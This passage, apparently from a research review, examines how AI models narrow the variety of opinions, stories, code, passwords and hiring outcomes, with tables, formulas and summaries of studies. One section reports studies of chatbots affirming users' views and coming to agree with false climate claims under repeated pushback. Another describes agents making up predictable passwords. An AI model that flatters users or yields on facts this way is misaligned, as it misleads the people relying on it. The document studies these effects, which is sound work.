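If this happens to everyone, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out opinions are, shrinks by the fraction λ. If a chatbot instead moves everyone by the same number of points, the spread stays the same, and if it pushes people further from the middle, the spread grows. The table shows each case for a population with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, ignoring people near the ends of the scale.

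| Effect on each person | New average | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 3 points up | 53 | 20 |
| Moves a tenth of the way towards 70 | 52 | 18 |
| Moves a tenth further from 50 | 50 | 22 |

An average shift in opinion is therefore little evidence of whether views are converging. A chatbot that argues for one side may move that side's opponents more than its supporters. This would bring the two groups' views closer together, but only if both groups talk to a chatbot on that side.

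Writers who expect convergence mostly infer it from how models behave. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, argues that models favour the centre of the range of human knowledge, and that relying on them heavily could harm public understanding. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece that draws on studies from several fields. The piece's lead author, Yalda Daryani, warns that "we may all start sounding very alike". She is predicting how people will communicate, and people who write alike may still disagree about politics.

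A direct test would measure how much people's opinions vary before and after they start using chatbots, and compare the change with that among similar people who don't use them. Almost no such measurements exist. Comparing the whole population before and after chatbots arrived would not be enough, because global communication technologies have contributed to a gradual loss of variety in language and thought (Sourati, 2026).

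The effect may also be hard to detect. If a fifth of the population used chatbots and each user moved a tenth of the way towards 70, the standard deviation for the whole population would fall from 20 to about 19.6. Two separate surveys would each need roughly 12,000 people to distinguish that fall from sampling noise.

### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A chatbot that adapts to its users could have the opposite effect. *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict* (Daniel, 2026) reports on a study that found chatbots endorse people's feelings and viewpoints much more than other people might. If chatbots tell both sides of a dispute that they are right, each side may become less willing to compromise.

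Disagreeing with a chatbot can also change its answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes tests by University College London for UNESCO. Models answered straightforward questions about climate science correctly around 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. A user who doubts that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change, and keeps disputing it, may therefore have that doubt confirmed, while a neighbour who simply asks will usually get the scientific answer.

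A reviewer could reject that confirmation because it is false, but agreement on questions of value is harder to fault. A chatbot might tell one user that the case for higher taxes is strong and another that the case against them is strong, and both answers could be reasonable. Chatbots show signs of such mirroring in ordinary advice. In the Waterloo study, they were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to someone who said they had owned one before, although the researchers call this result tentative. In the Princeton election study, ChatGPT's answers with memory on also shifted slightly towards the user's own party.

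These findings show that some answers adapt to the user's views, but not that populations have become more polarized. Opinions could also converge on some topics and polarize on others. People with no view on a subject may all receive the same standard explanation, while those with strong views hear their own opinions repeated. A survey that averaged over many topics could then find little change in the spread of opinion, even if chatbots had affected opinion on every topic.

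## Stories, ideas and code that grow alike

Many people now use the same few AI models to produce plots, slogans and computer code. Several studies have found that work made this way becomes more similar. Researchers disagree about how much, because the result depends on which texts they compare and whether they look at wording or ideas. The similarity is often harmless, but it plainly does harm in one small technical case, passwords, because a model can give many people the same apparently random string.

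### Better stories that resemble each other

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in *Science Advances* in 2024 as *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They asked people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from a language model, and others could get up to five. Separate readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories also resembled each other more than the unaided ones.

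Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking an idea from the model, but if they all do, the public gets a narrower range of stories. A reviewer who read only one of the stories would notice the improvement but not the narrower range.

To measure resemblance, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

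cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The average score over all pairs of texts measures how alike a collection is.

We can't tell whether a score of 0.8 is high without knowing what ordinary texts on the same subject score. The best-known dispute in this field centres on this problem.

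### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied models' own answers, rather than people who used a model, as Doshi and Hauser had. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions (those with many possible good answers) that real users had asked chatbots, and tested more than 70 models on a selection of them. They sampled each model repeatedly to measure how similar its answers were to each other and to those of other models.

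Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79% of the sets of answers that one model gave to one question, the average similarity was above 0.8. More surprisingly, different models also gave similar answers. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinct style.

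Their main example was a request to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed "just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If different companies' models converge like this, a user can't escape the sameness by switching chatbots, and a developer who trains a new model on the output of several others gets less variety than expected.

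Jiang and colleagues suggest one way training could contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less closely when people liked several answers about equally. A reward model that consistently scores one of two equally good answers higher will train the chatbot to give that one. This is a plausible cause, but they did not test it and say that the mechanism remains an open question.

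They also tried min-p sampling, which changes how a model picks each word and is meant to increase variety. Even with it, 61.2% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to fix the problem during training.

### A stricter comparison

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the illustration, the baseline and the proposed remedy. They put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, for time and 11 other topics such as love, food and the internet. They also obtained 2,150 of the original answers about time, from 43 models.

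Three grouping methods each found more than two groups for every topic, contradicting the two-cluster result. Since all three methods rely on embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read each answer and record its metaphors for time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers used several metaphors. In the original data, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

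The answers still look alike after this correction. If two users each receive one of the new answers at random, both get a river about 65% of the time (0.805²), compared with 81% in the original data. The main example therefore understated how far one metaphor dominates. But answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so the example exaggerates how alike the models' answers are in general. A version of *Artificial Hivemind* dated 6 October 2026 still presents the weaver as a secondary cluster, but includes the caveat that the contrast with the river may oversimplify how creative answers vary.

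The dispute over the baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Almost any two answers to the same question will look alike by that comparison, since a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic or vocabulary. For their baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

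| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same question, all pairs, with min-p sampling | above 0.8 | 61.2% |

Most of the apparent gap disappears when the question stays the same, though pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models, so a count of eight fits separate styles better than a single shared one.

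Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter baseline also has a weakness. It uses answers written by models, so if all models share a style, the baseline pairs will be more similar too, and the baseline may hide some real homogenization. Human answers would settle this, but neither group has them. The river is an ancient human metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

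They argue that one sampling method's failure as a remedy is weak evidence about other methods, particularly since the min-p developers' own data show no gain in variety. They also tested five rewordings of the request. Asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery worked best, nearly tripling one measure of how many independent directions the answers varied in, from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

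That is a real change, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more of the answers became too odd to classify. Nobody checked whether the answers were still good. The experiment shows that developers can change the measured variety without retraining the model, for instance by rewording users' requests before they reach the model, but not that this gives users a wider choice of good ideas.

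The best supported part of the original claim is that each model's answers are repetitive. Among the newer models, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the earlier result. The evidence that different models converge on similar answers is weaker than it first appeared, and no comparison yet shows that models' answers to these questions are less varied than people's.

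### Reviews and code measured against human work

For other tasks, human work is easier to find. Wu and colleagues define generative monoculture as a narrowing between the human texts a model probably learned from and the texts it produces. They choose some attribute h, such as how positive a review is, and a measure of spread, and test whether

spread of h(model texts) < spread of h(human texts)

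The comparison covered 742 books, with ten Goodreads reviews of each. Readers' reviews were very negative on average for some books and very positive for others. For nearly all the same books, Llama-2-chat's reviews averaged above 0.85 on a positivity scale from 0 to 1. Any one of the model's reviews could pass for an enthusiast's opinion, but together they hide which books readers disliked.

The same definition covers improvements, such as the shift towards efficient code mentioned earlier. In programming tasks, the models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than human solutions did but were more often correct.

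They tested models from 2023 and early 2024 and found that changing the sampling settings or asking the model to write as a particular person did little to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success by rewording the prompt, but they studied metaphors rather than reviews and used newer models and different measures. The two results are compatible, since a prompt could vary a model's imagery without making it more likely to criticize a book.

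### How 42 took over

Even when a model gives similar answers, the finished work may differ, because people choose, edit and discard what they get. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 finished programs submitted to 285 Kaggle competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. Kaggle is a website where contestants write programs that learn from data.

His simplest example is the random seed. These programs use random numbers, for instance to split data into two parts, and a seed is a starting value that lets others reproduce the same sequence. Programmers usually consider the value unimportant, and many had long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once.

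Since 42 was already spreading, Burtch needed to separate any effect of AI from the existing trend. He used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line before an event and another after it:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Postₜ + β₃(t × Postₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the percentage of seeded submissions that used 42, and t is the time in months from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Postₜ is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, β₃ is the change in slope after it, and εₜ is the month's random variation.

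Burtch found no sudden jump, but the share began rising faster. It had been rising by 0.315 points a month, and that monthly rise increased by 0.918 points, to about 1.23. His text gives 0.92 as the new monthly rise, but in his equation this is the amount added to the old one. The 1.23 figure also fits the data better, because a rise of 0.92 points a month from 42% in late 2022 would have brought the share to only about 81% by May 2026. If the old trend had continued, the share would have been about 55% by then.

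The method doesn't identify what changed the trend. New software libraries, popular tutorials or a different mix of contestants could all have produced a similar change. The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and it puts the break at ChatGPT's release even though people adopted coding assistants gradually.

To test the link more directly, Burtch trained a classifier to recognize comments written by language models. For the same contestant and competition, moving from the bottom to the top of the classifier's scale was associated with a 12.5-point higher chance of using 42. This supports a role for AI but accounts for little of the rise. The classifier marked about 17% of submissions as AI-assisted by mid-2026, which would explain roughly two points (17% of 12.5) of the 37-point gap between the actual share and the old trend. Burtch regards the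 classifier as a lower bound on AI use, since contestants can delete or rewrite the comments. Contestants may also have picked up 42 from each other's code.

### Similar wording, different methods

People who use the same seed may still solve problems differently, so Burtch compared programs within each competition using two representations. The first, TF-IDF, counts the terms and pairs of adjacent terms in a program and gives more weight to those that few programs contain. It is sensitive to literal text, such as variable names. The second is an embedding from Voyage code-3, a model trained to find code that does a similar job even when the text differs. Before comparing the programs, Burtch masked the seeds and removed the comments so that neither could affect the result.

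He checked the two representations on 25 artificial programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The table gives average distances, calculated as 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Pair of programs | Distance in literal text (TF-IDF) | Distance in approach (Voyage) |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

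In the real competitions, the literal text converged. The average distance held steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT, then fell by about 0.0017 a month relative to that trend, or roughly 0.07 in total by mid-2026. Burtch found the same pattern among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so newcomers who rely on AI can't fully explain it.

For approach, the estimated change was −0.0007 a month and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of stability, because the 95% confidence interval (−0.0021 to 0.0006) includes a faster fall than the one in literal text. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which a competition's programs vary, provides stronger evidence. It fell by 0.160 a month for literal text relative to the earlier trend, while the interval for approach was −0.019 to 0.106, which allows for only a slight decline.

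However, competitions with more AI-assisted submissions had somewhat more similar approaches on the distance measure. This association was half as strong as the one for literal text, so methods may have converged somewhat, but less than wording did.

Variable names, libraries and the routines for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm showed no significant convergence. Burtch's explanation is that code converges where people leave decisions to the assistant. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not which random seed to set or how to load the data, so the assistant uses its usual defaults.

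This could also explain why stories become more alike when writers take their ideas from a model, as they did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Burtch cites a more recent experiment in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas, as one would expect if the students came up with the ideas themselves. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experimenter could do so by giving programmers the same assistant and randomly assigning which decisions they must make themselves.

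The pattern on Kaggle may also be a favourable case, because contestants have to beat each other and so have a reason to look for unusual methods. A programmer who wants a bug fixed quickly may not care how the assistant does it. As people hand over larger tasks, they leave more choices of method to the model, and convergence could spread from variable names to whole solutions.

### Passwords that many people share

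A seed works just as well if everyone uses it, whereas a password is useful only if others can't guess it. Security specialists measure this in bits of entropy. If a generator produces password i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A generator that picks equally often among eight passwords has 3 bits of entropy, because 2³ = 8. Suppose it instead produces one of them half the time and the other seven equally often. Its entropy falls only to 2.4 bits, but an attacker's first guess can succeed half the time instead of one time in eight. The probability of the most likely password can therefore matter more than the entropy, which is an average over all of them.

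For *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers at the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times in February 2026, each time in a new conversation. They got only 30 different passwords, and one appeared 18 times. Password checkers, including KeePass's, rated a password from the model at around 100 bits because it was long and mixed letters, digits and symbols. But if the model gives one password 36% of the time, that password offers only about 1.5 bits of protection against a first guess (−log₂ 0.36).

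Averages can hide how often a model repeats the same output. VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* puts Claude's passwords at 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for a properly random 16-character string. In Irregular's sample, a single guess would have matched 18 of 50 passwords, even though 27 bits would seem to require about 134 million guesses.

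Fifty requests with one wording give only a rough estimate of that rate. GitGuardian, another security company, followed up with 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Claude Opus 4.6 again did worst, with only 35% of its passwords distinct. Models in the GPT-5 family never repeated a password, but their passwords were still unsafe. GPT-5.2, for example, put "7!" in 52% of its passwords, and such patterns greatly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. Models from four companies shared some fragments, so switching models offers only partial protection.

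Model-generated passwords are a particularly clear case of aggregate harm, because a password is weaker the more often the model gives the same or a similar one to other people. Asking for a second password in a new conversation reveals more about this weakness than studying the first, however closely.

The practical damage so far appears limited. GitGuardian classified 34 million passwords that people exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and attributed about 28,000, or 0.08%, to language models. Even that count is uncertain, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human password in 1,000 would produce more than 28,000 false matches. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, concludes that the problem is not widespread. Neither company reports a break-in that relied on a predictable AI password.

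The risk may be greater when nobody asked for a password. Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, sometimes need one while setting up a database. They often call a standard random generator, but Irregular found that small changes in wording affected whether they did. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used a proper generator when asked to "generate" a password, and made one up when asked to "suggest" one. A developer who never mentioned passwords has left the choice of method to the agent, much as Kaggle contestants leave the choice of seed.

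Predictable AI-generated passwords have an unusually simple remedy. OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, relays advice to avoid such passwords and replace any already in use. Developers can also instruct agents to call a secure generator whenever they need a password. This works because a password only needs to be unpredictable, and a random generator's output is less predictable than a language model's. No such tool can produce plots or book reviews that are both varied and good.

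### When sameness does damage

Whether similarity is harmful depends largely on how a thing's value changes when other people have it too. Shared variable names make code easier for strangers to read, and a shared efficient algorithm saves everyone time. Using 42 as the random seed is also usually harmless, although Burtch cites research showing that the seed can affect how well some models train. If everyone tests their programs with 42, they may all fail to notice when a method works well only with that seed.

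If 1,000 companies write their own login routines, an attacker has to find a weakness in each one. If an AI assistant gives them all the same routine, a single weakness may let the attacker into all 1,000. Wu and colleagues warn of repeated vulnerabilities of this kind. The shared routine might still be safer than what most of the companies would have written, so a typical year could have fewer break-ins even as the worst year became much worse.

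Burtch's data contain a mild version of this. Kaggle shows contestants a public ranking during a competition but decides the result on data they have not seen. A program that fits the quirks of the public test can rank well and then drop in the final results. In 129 competitions, severe collective drops were about twice as common where the submissions were most alike, though a typical competition with similar submissions did no worse than a typical one with varied submissions. A weakness shared by many programs would produce this pattern, because it does harm only when the final data expose it. But most of the differences in similarity come from the competitions' tasks rather than from changes over time, so the result doesn't show that AI made the drops worse.

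With stories, the possible loss falls on readers and is harder to measure. A reader may enjoy a single AI-assisted story more but tire of the same plots after reading 50. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate whole collections instead of single stories, to see whether the improvement in each story outweighs the repetition.

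## Hiring: the same cover letters and the same rejections

Applicants now use AI models to write cover letters, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. If anyone can produce a good cover letter in seconds, the letter no longer helps an employer recognize a good worker. If many employers share a screening model, they can all reject the same person. Researchers have measured the effect on cover letters in a real labour market, but the evidence for shared rejections comes mostly from theory and laboratory tests.

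### How a letter works as a signal

Economists usually explain cover letters with a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. An employer can learn from a signal if it takes good workers less effort than it takes others. Suppose an able applicant needs 10 minutes to write a letter tailored to a job, because she understands the work, while a less able one needs 40. If the better chance of getting the job is worth 20 minutes of effort, only the able applicant will write one. The employer can then recognize her by her letter, even if the job involves no writing.

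If a chatbot lets two applicants each write a tailored cover letter in one minute, both send one and the employer can't tell the applicants apart. Each letter may be honest and clearer than what the applicant would have written alone, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to either.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this account on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin explains in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, so any extra information about an applicant is valuable.

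The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored all proposals from before ChatGPT's release and a sample of later ones on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job description and understood the task. The combined score runs from 0 to 18 and gives extra weight to tailoring, but a proposal gets no credit for tailoring if it nearly duplicates another by the same freelancer.

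Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore had good reason to reward a high score, but by 2024 they rewarded it much less.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helped as much as one extra standard deviation in score | $26 | $15 |

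The score also stopped predicting whether a freelancer would do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time even scored higher.

Scores for how well the proposals were tailored varied more than before. Employers could still distinguish a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could infer less about the applicant from the difference. An auditor who looked only for growing similarity, as researchers did with stories and code, could therefore miss this harm.

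### Who loses when letters stop working

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which a freelancer of ability a who puts effort e into a proposal bears a cost of

Cost = e² / (2 exp(a))

Abler people therefore find the same effort easier. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other evidence of ability, because visible characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Abler freelancers also tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they did worse once employers chose more by price.

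In the simulation, employers gained slightly (less than 1%) because a 5% fall in average wages made up for the weaker hires. Freelancers' total gains from work, after subtracting their costs, fell by 4%.

These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, but employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight, so the real shift was presumably smaller. The model also estimates ability from each freelancer's effort and price, because nobody measured it directly.

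Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the website's writing tool. It launched in April 2023 only for freelancers on certain paid plans, so the researchers could compare people with and without access. Access made letters more tailored, especially for those whose earlier letters were generic. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%.

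That link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but the result suggests that freelancers who still wrote their own benefited less from them because others were using AI. Employers relied more on reputation, which may favour established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which assumed that letters had lost all their value and that the market had fully adjusted.

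*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites research in which a different kind of writing assistance, which did not generate text, increased hiring by making CVs clearer. In an interview, Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can blur or sharpen the differences between applicants, depending on conditions. For instance, if able people also get more out of the tool, their letters may stand out even more. But *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models mainly improved weaker applicants' letters. These applicants did not get more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

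### Ten employers with the same error rate

Suppose ten employers use AI to screen CVs, and each wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and see the same CV, they make the same errors, and 20% of good applicants get no interview with any of them.

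In both cases, every employer's error rate is 20% and a good applicant gets eight interviews on average, so auditing any one employer would show no difference. But more than 99% of good applicants get at least five interviews when errors are independent, whereas with a shared model, four in five get all ten and the rest get none.

Even partly shared errors have a large effect. Suppose every employer's system misreads the CVs of the same 5% of good applicants and rejects them, and each employer independently rejects enough other good applicants to bring its error rate to 20%. About one good applicant in 20 then gets no interview, nearly 500,000 times as many as if all the errors were independent. The shared errors do not average out across employers, as in the two-road example.

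*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that human recruiters' decisions are correlated too, since companies may want the same skills and recruiters may share the same prejudices. But it also cites a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met prejudice at one firm had a better chance at another. A shared model could remove that second chance. HireVue, which sells screening software, claimed more than 700 client companies in 2021. Clients of the same vendor may still use different settings or weigh the results differently, so this figure doesn't show how often they reject the same people.

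### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

A shared model can also hurt the employers who use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm, yet both end up with worse hires.

In their model, two firms choose from the same applicants. Each firm ranks them either with its own evaluator, who errs independently of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

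Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, two good and one weak. A firm's own evaluator ranks the weak applicant first 10% of the time and second 30% of the time. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking him first 4% of the time and second 29% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second hires the weak applicant 29% of the time, because whenever he is ranked second, its rival has already taken the good applicant above him.

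If each firm uses its own evaluator, the second firm's ranking is independent of the first's. The weak applicant is still available 90% of the time, and the second firm's evaluator ranks him above the remaining good applicant 25% of the time (10% plus half of 30%), so the second firm hires him only 22.5% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring him, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

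| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 16.25% | 17% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.3% | 16.5% |

Each firm makes fewer bad hires with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each has a 16.5% chance of hiring the weak applicant, compared with 16.25% if both keep their own evaluators.

The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent opinion helps more than a small gain in accuracy. Eventually the algorithm becomes good enough that the firm would do equally well with either one. At that point, it would do better if both firms used their own evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better applicants available. With a slightly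 better algorithm, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both still do worse than if neither used it.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Accuracy can vary smoothly, and the ranking approaches the true order as accuracy increases.
- A more accurate ranking picks a better applicant on average, and never a worse one on average when some applicants are unavailable.
- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.
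- A firm that chooses second does better on average if the firm before it is less accurate.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this result. Many other algorithms would improve hiring. If the algorithm in the example ranked the weak applicant second only 20% of the time, each firm's chance of hiring him would fall to 12%.

Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* finds that independent evaluations have a modest advantage with two firms and a much larger one with many. If very large errors are rare enough, an applicant's best score across many firms is roughly her true quality plus a bonus for luck that is nearly the same for everyone, so the firms together hire almost exactly the best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) limits the possible loss in a related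 model to a factor of two and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave, though this limit still allows the market to lose half its potential value in the worst case.

### Measuring whether the same people fail everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns the quality of hires. Bommasani and colleagues instead wanted to measure what happens to applicants, so they compared the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently:

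H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i. Independent failures would give a score of 1. A higher score means that failures fall on the same people more often than that, which is called outcome homogenization. Two employers who share a model with a 20% error rate score 0.2/0.04, or 5. Ten such employers score about two million, so scores are hard to compare between markets with different numbers of employers.

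In experiments, systems that learned from the same training data produced reliably more homogeneous outcomes on three datasets used to study fairness. Building several systems on one large general-purpose model gave mixed results, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee shared failures. Outcomes were more homogeneous when developers left that model unchanged and trained only a simple final step for each task than when they retrained the whole model. These were benchmark tests on models that predate ChatGPT, such as RoBERTa, so they are weak evidence of how often today's screening systems reject the same applicants.

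Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that people got a wrong result from every available system more often than the systems' separate error rates would predict. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already handled correctly and did little for those whom every system got wrong. None of these systems screened job applicants, but the finding suggests that better models alone may not help applicants who are rejected everywhere.

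### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Employers who choose different language models may still get similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two sets of test questions and a CV-screening task. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

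In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether random choice is the right baseline. Some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated models tend to fail on them together. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

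But their second experiment shows that this adjustment can hide real similarity. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. Jo and colleagues cannot tell which explanation accounts for their main result.

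If every model misjudges a good applicant with an unusual CV, she gets no interviews, whether the CV is hard to read or the models have all learned the same prejudice. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because using more varied models would help against a learned prejudice but might do little for a CV that is hard for most models to read.

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models agree when they assess job candidates. Nine models scored 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, based on real CVs and job advertisements. Their rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

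Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers chose the candidates. For each job, they took 25 whose CVs closely matched the advertisement and 25 whose CVs matched it less well. If the models had separated the two groups perfectly and ranked people at random within each, the correlation would already have been about 0.75. The models must therefore also have agreed to some extent within the groups. But agreement doesn't mean the models were wrong, and the researchers had no record of who would have done the job well, so the study can't show how many good applicants all nine models would reject.

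The study also tested writing and screening models together. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, and the screening models favoured similar letters. They consistently disfavoured letters from two small models that an applicant can run free on a laptop. The effect shrank considerably when the screeners also saw the CV. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a disfavoured model and weaker ones a favoured model, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the model that wrote their letter. The loss is modest at one employer, but someone who can't afford a better writing tool might face it at every employer that uses such a screener.

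Some screening models were also biased toward letters they had generated. This bias might make outcomes more varied if employers used different screeners, because an applicant whose letter did badly with one could do better with another. If most employers used the same model, everyone who wrote their letter with it would have an advantage at all of those employers.

### What is wrong with being shut out everywhere

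In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person affected. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can try elsewhere, and the next employer will probably have different quirks. If many employers use the same model, however, its quirks can exclude the applicant from a large part of the job market. Creel and Hellman locate the moral problem in this loss of opportunity, which a model can cause even if it passes the usual tests of fairness between groups. The people wrongly rejected may have nothing in common except, say, an unusual CV layout.

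Rejection by every employer may be correct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of people who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam. Every firm should turn them down, and the market would not be fairer if some firms hired them. A count of people who get no interviews therefore overstates the harm unless it includes only those who could have done the job. Employers often disagree about who could have, which makes the harm harder to measure than speech recognition errors.

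Another reply is that if firms fill the same number of positions either way, a shared model changes who gets hired but not how many. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* finds that applicants can even be better off on average, because someone whom one firm wants is wanted by all of them and can choose the job she likes best. This answers the claim that a shared model harms applicants as a whole. But Creel and Hellman's argument is about the people the model leaves out, and a wider choice for successful applicants does not compensate someone who could have done the work and got no offers.

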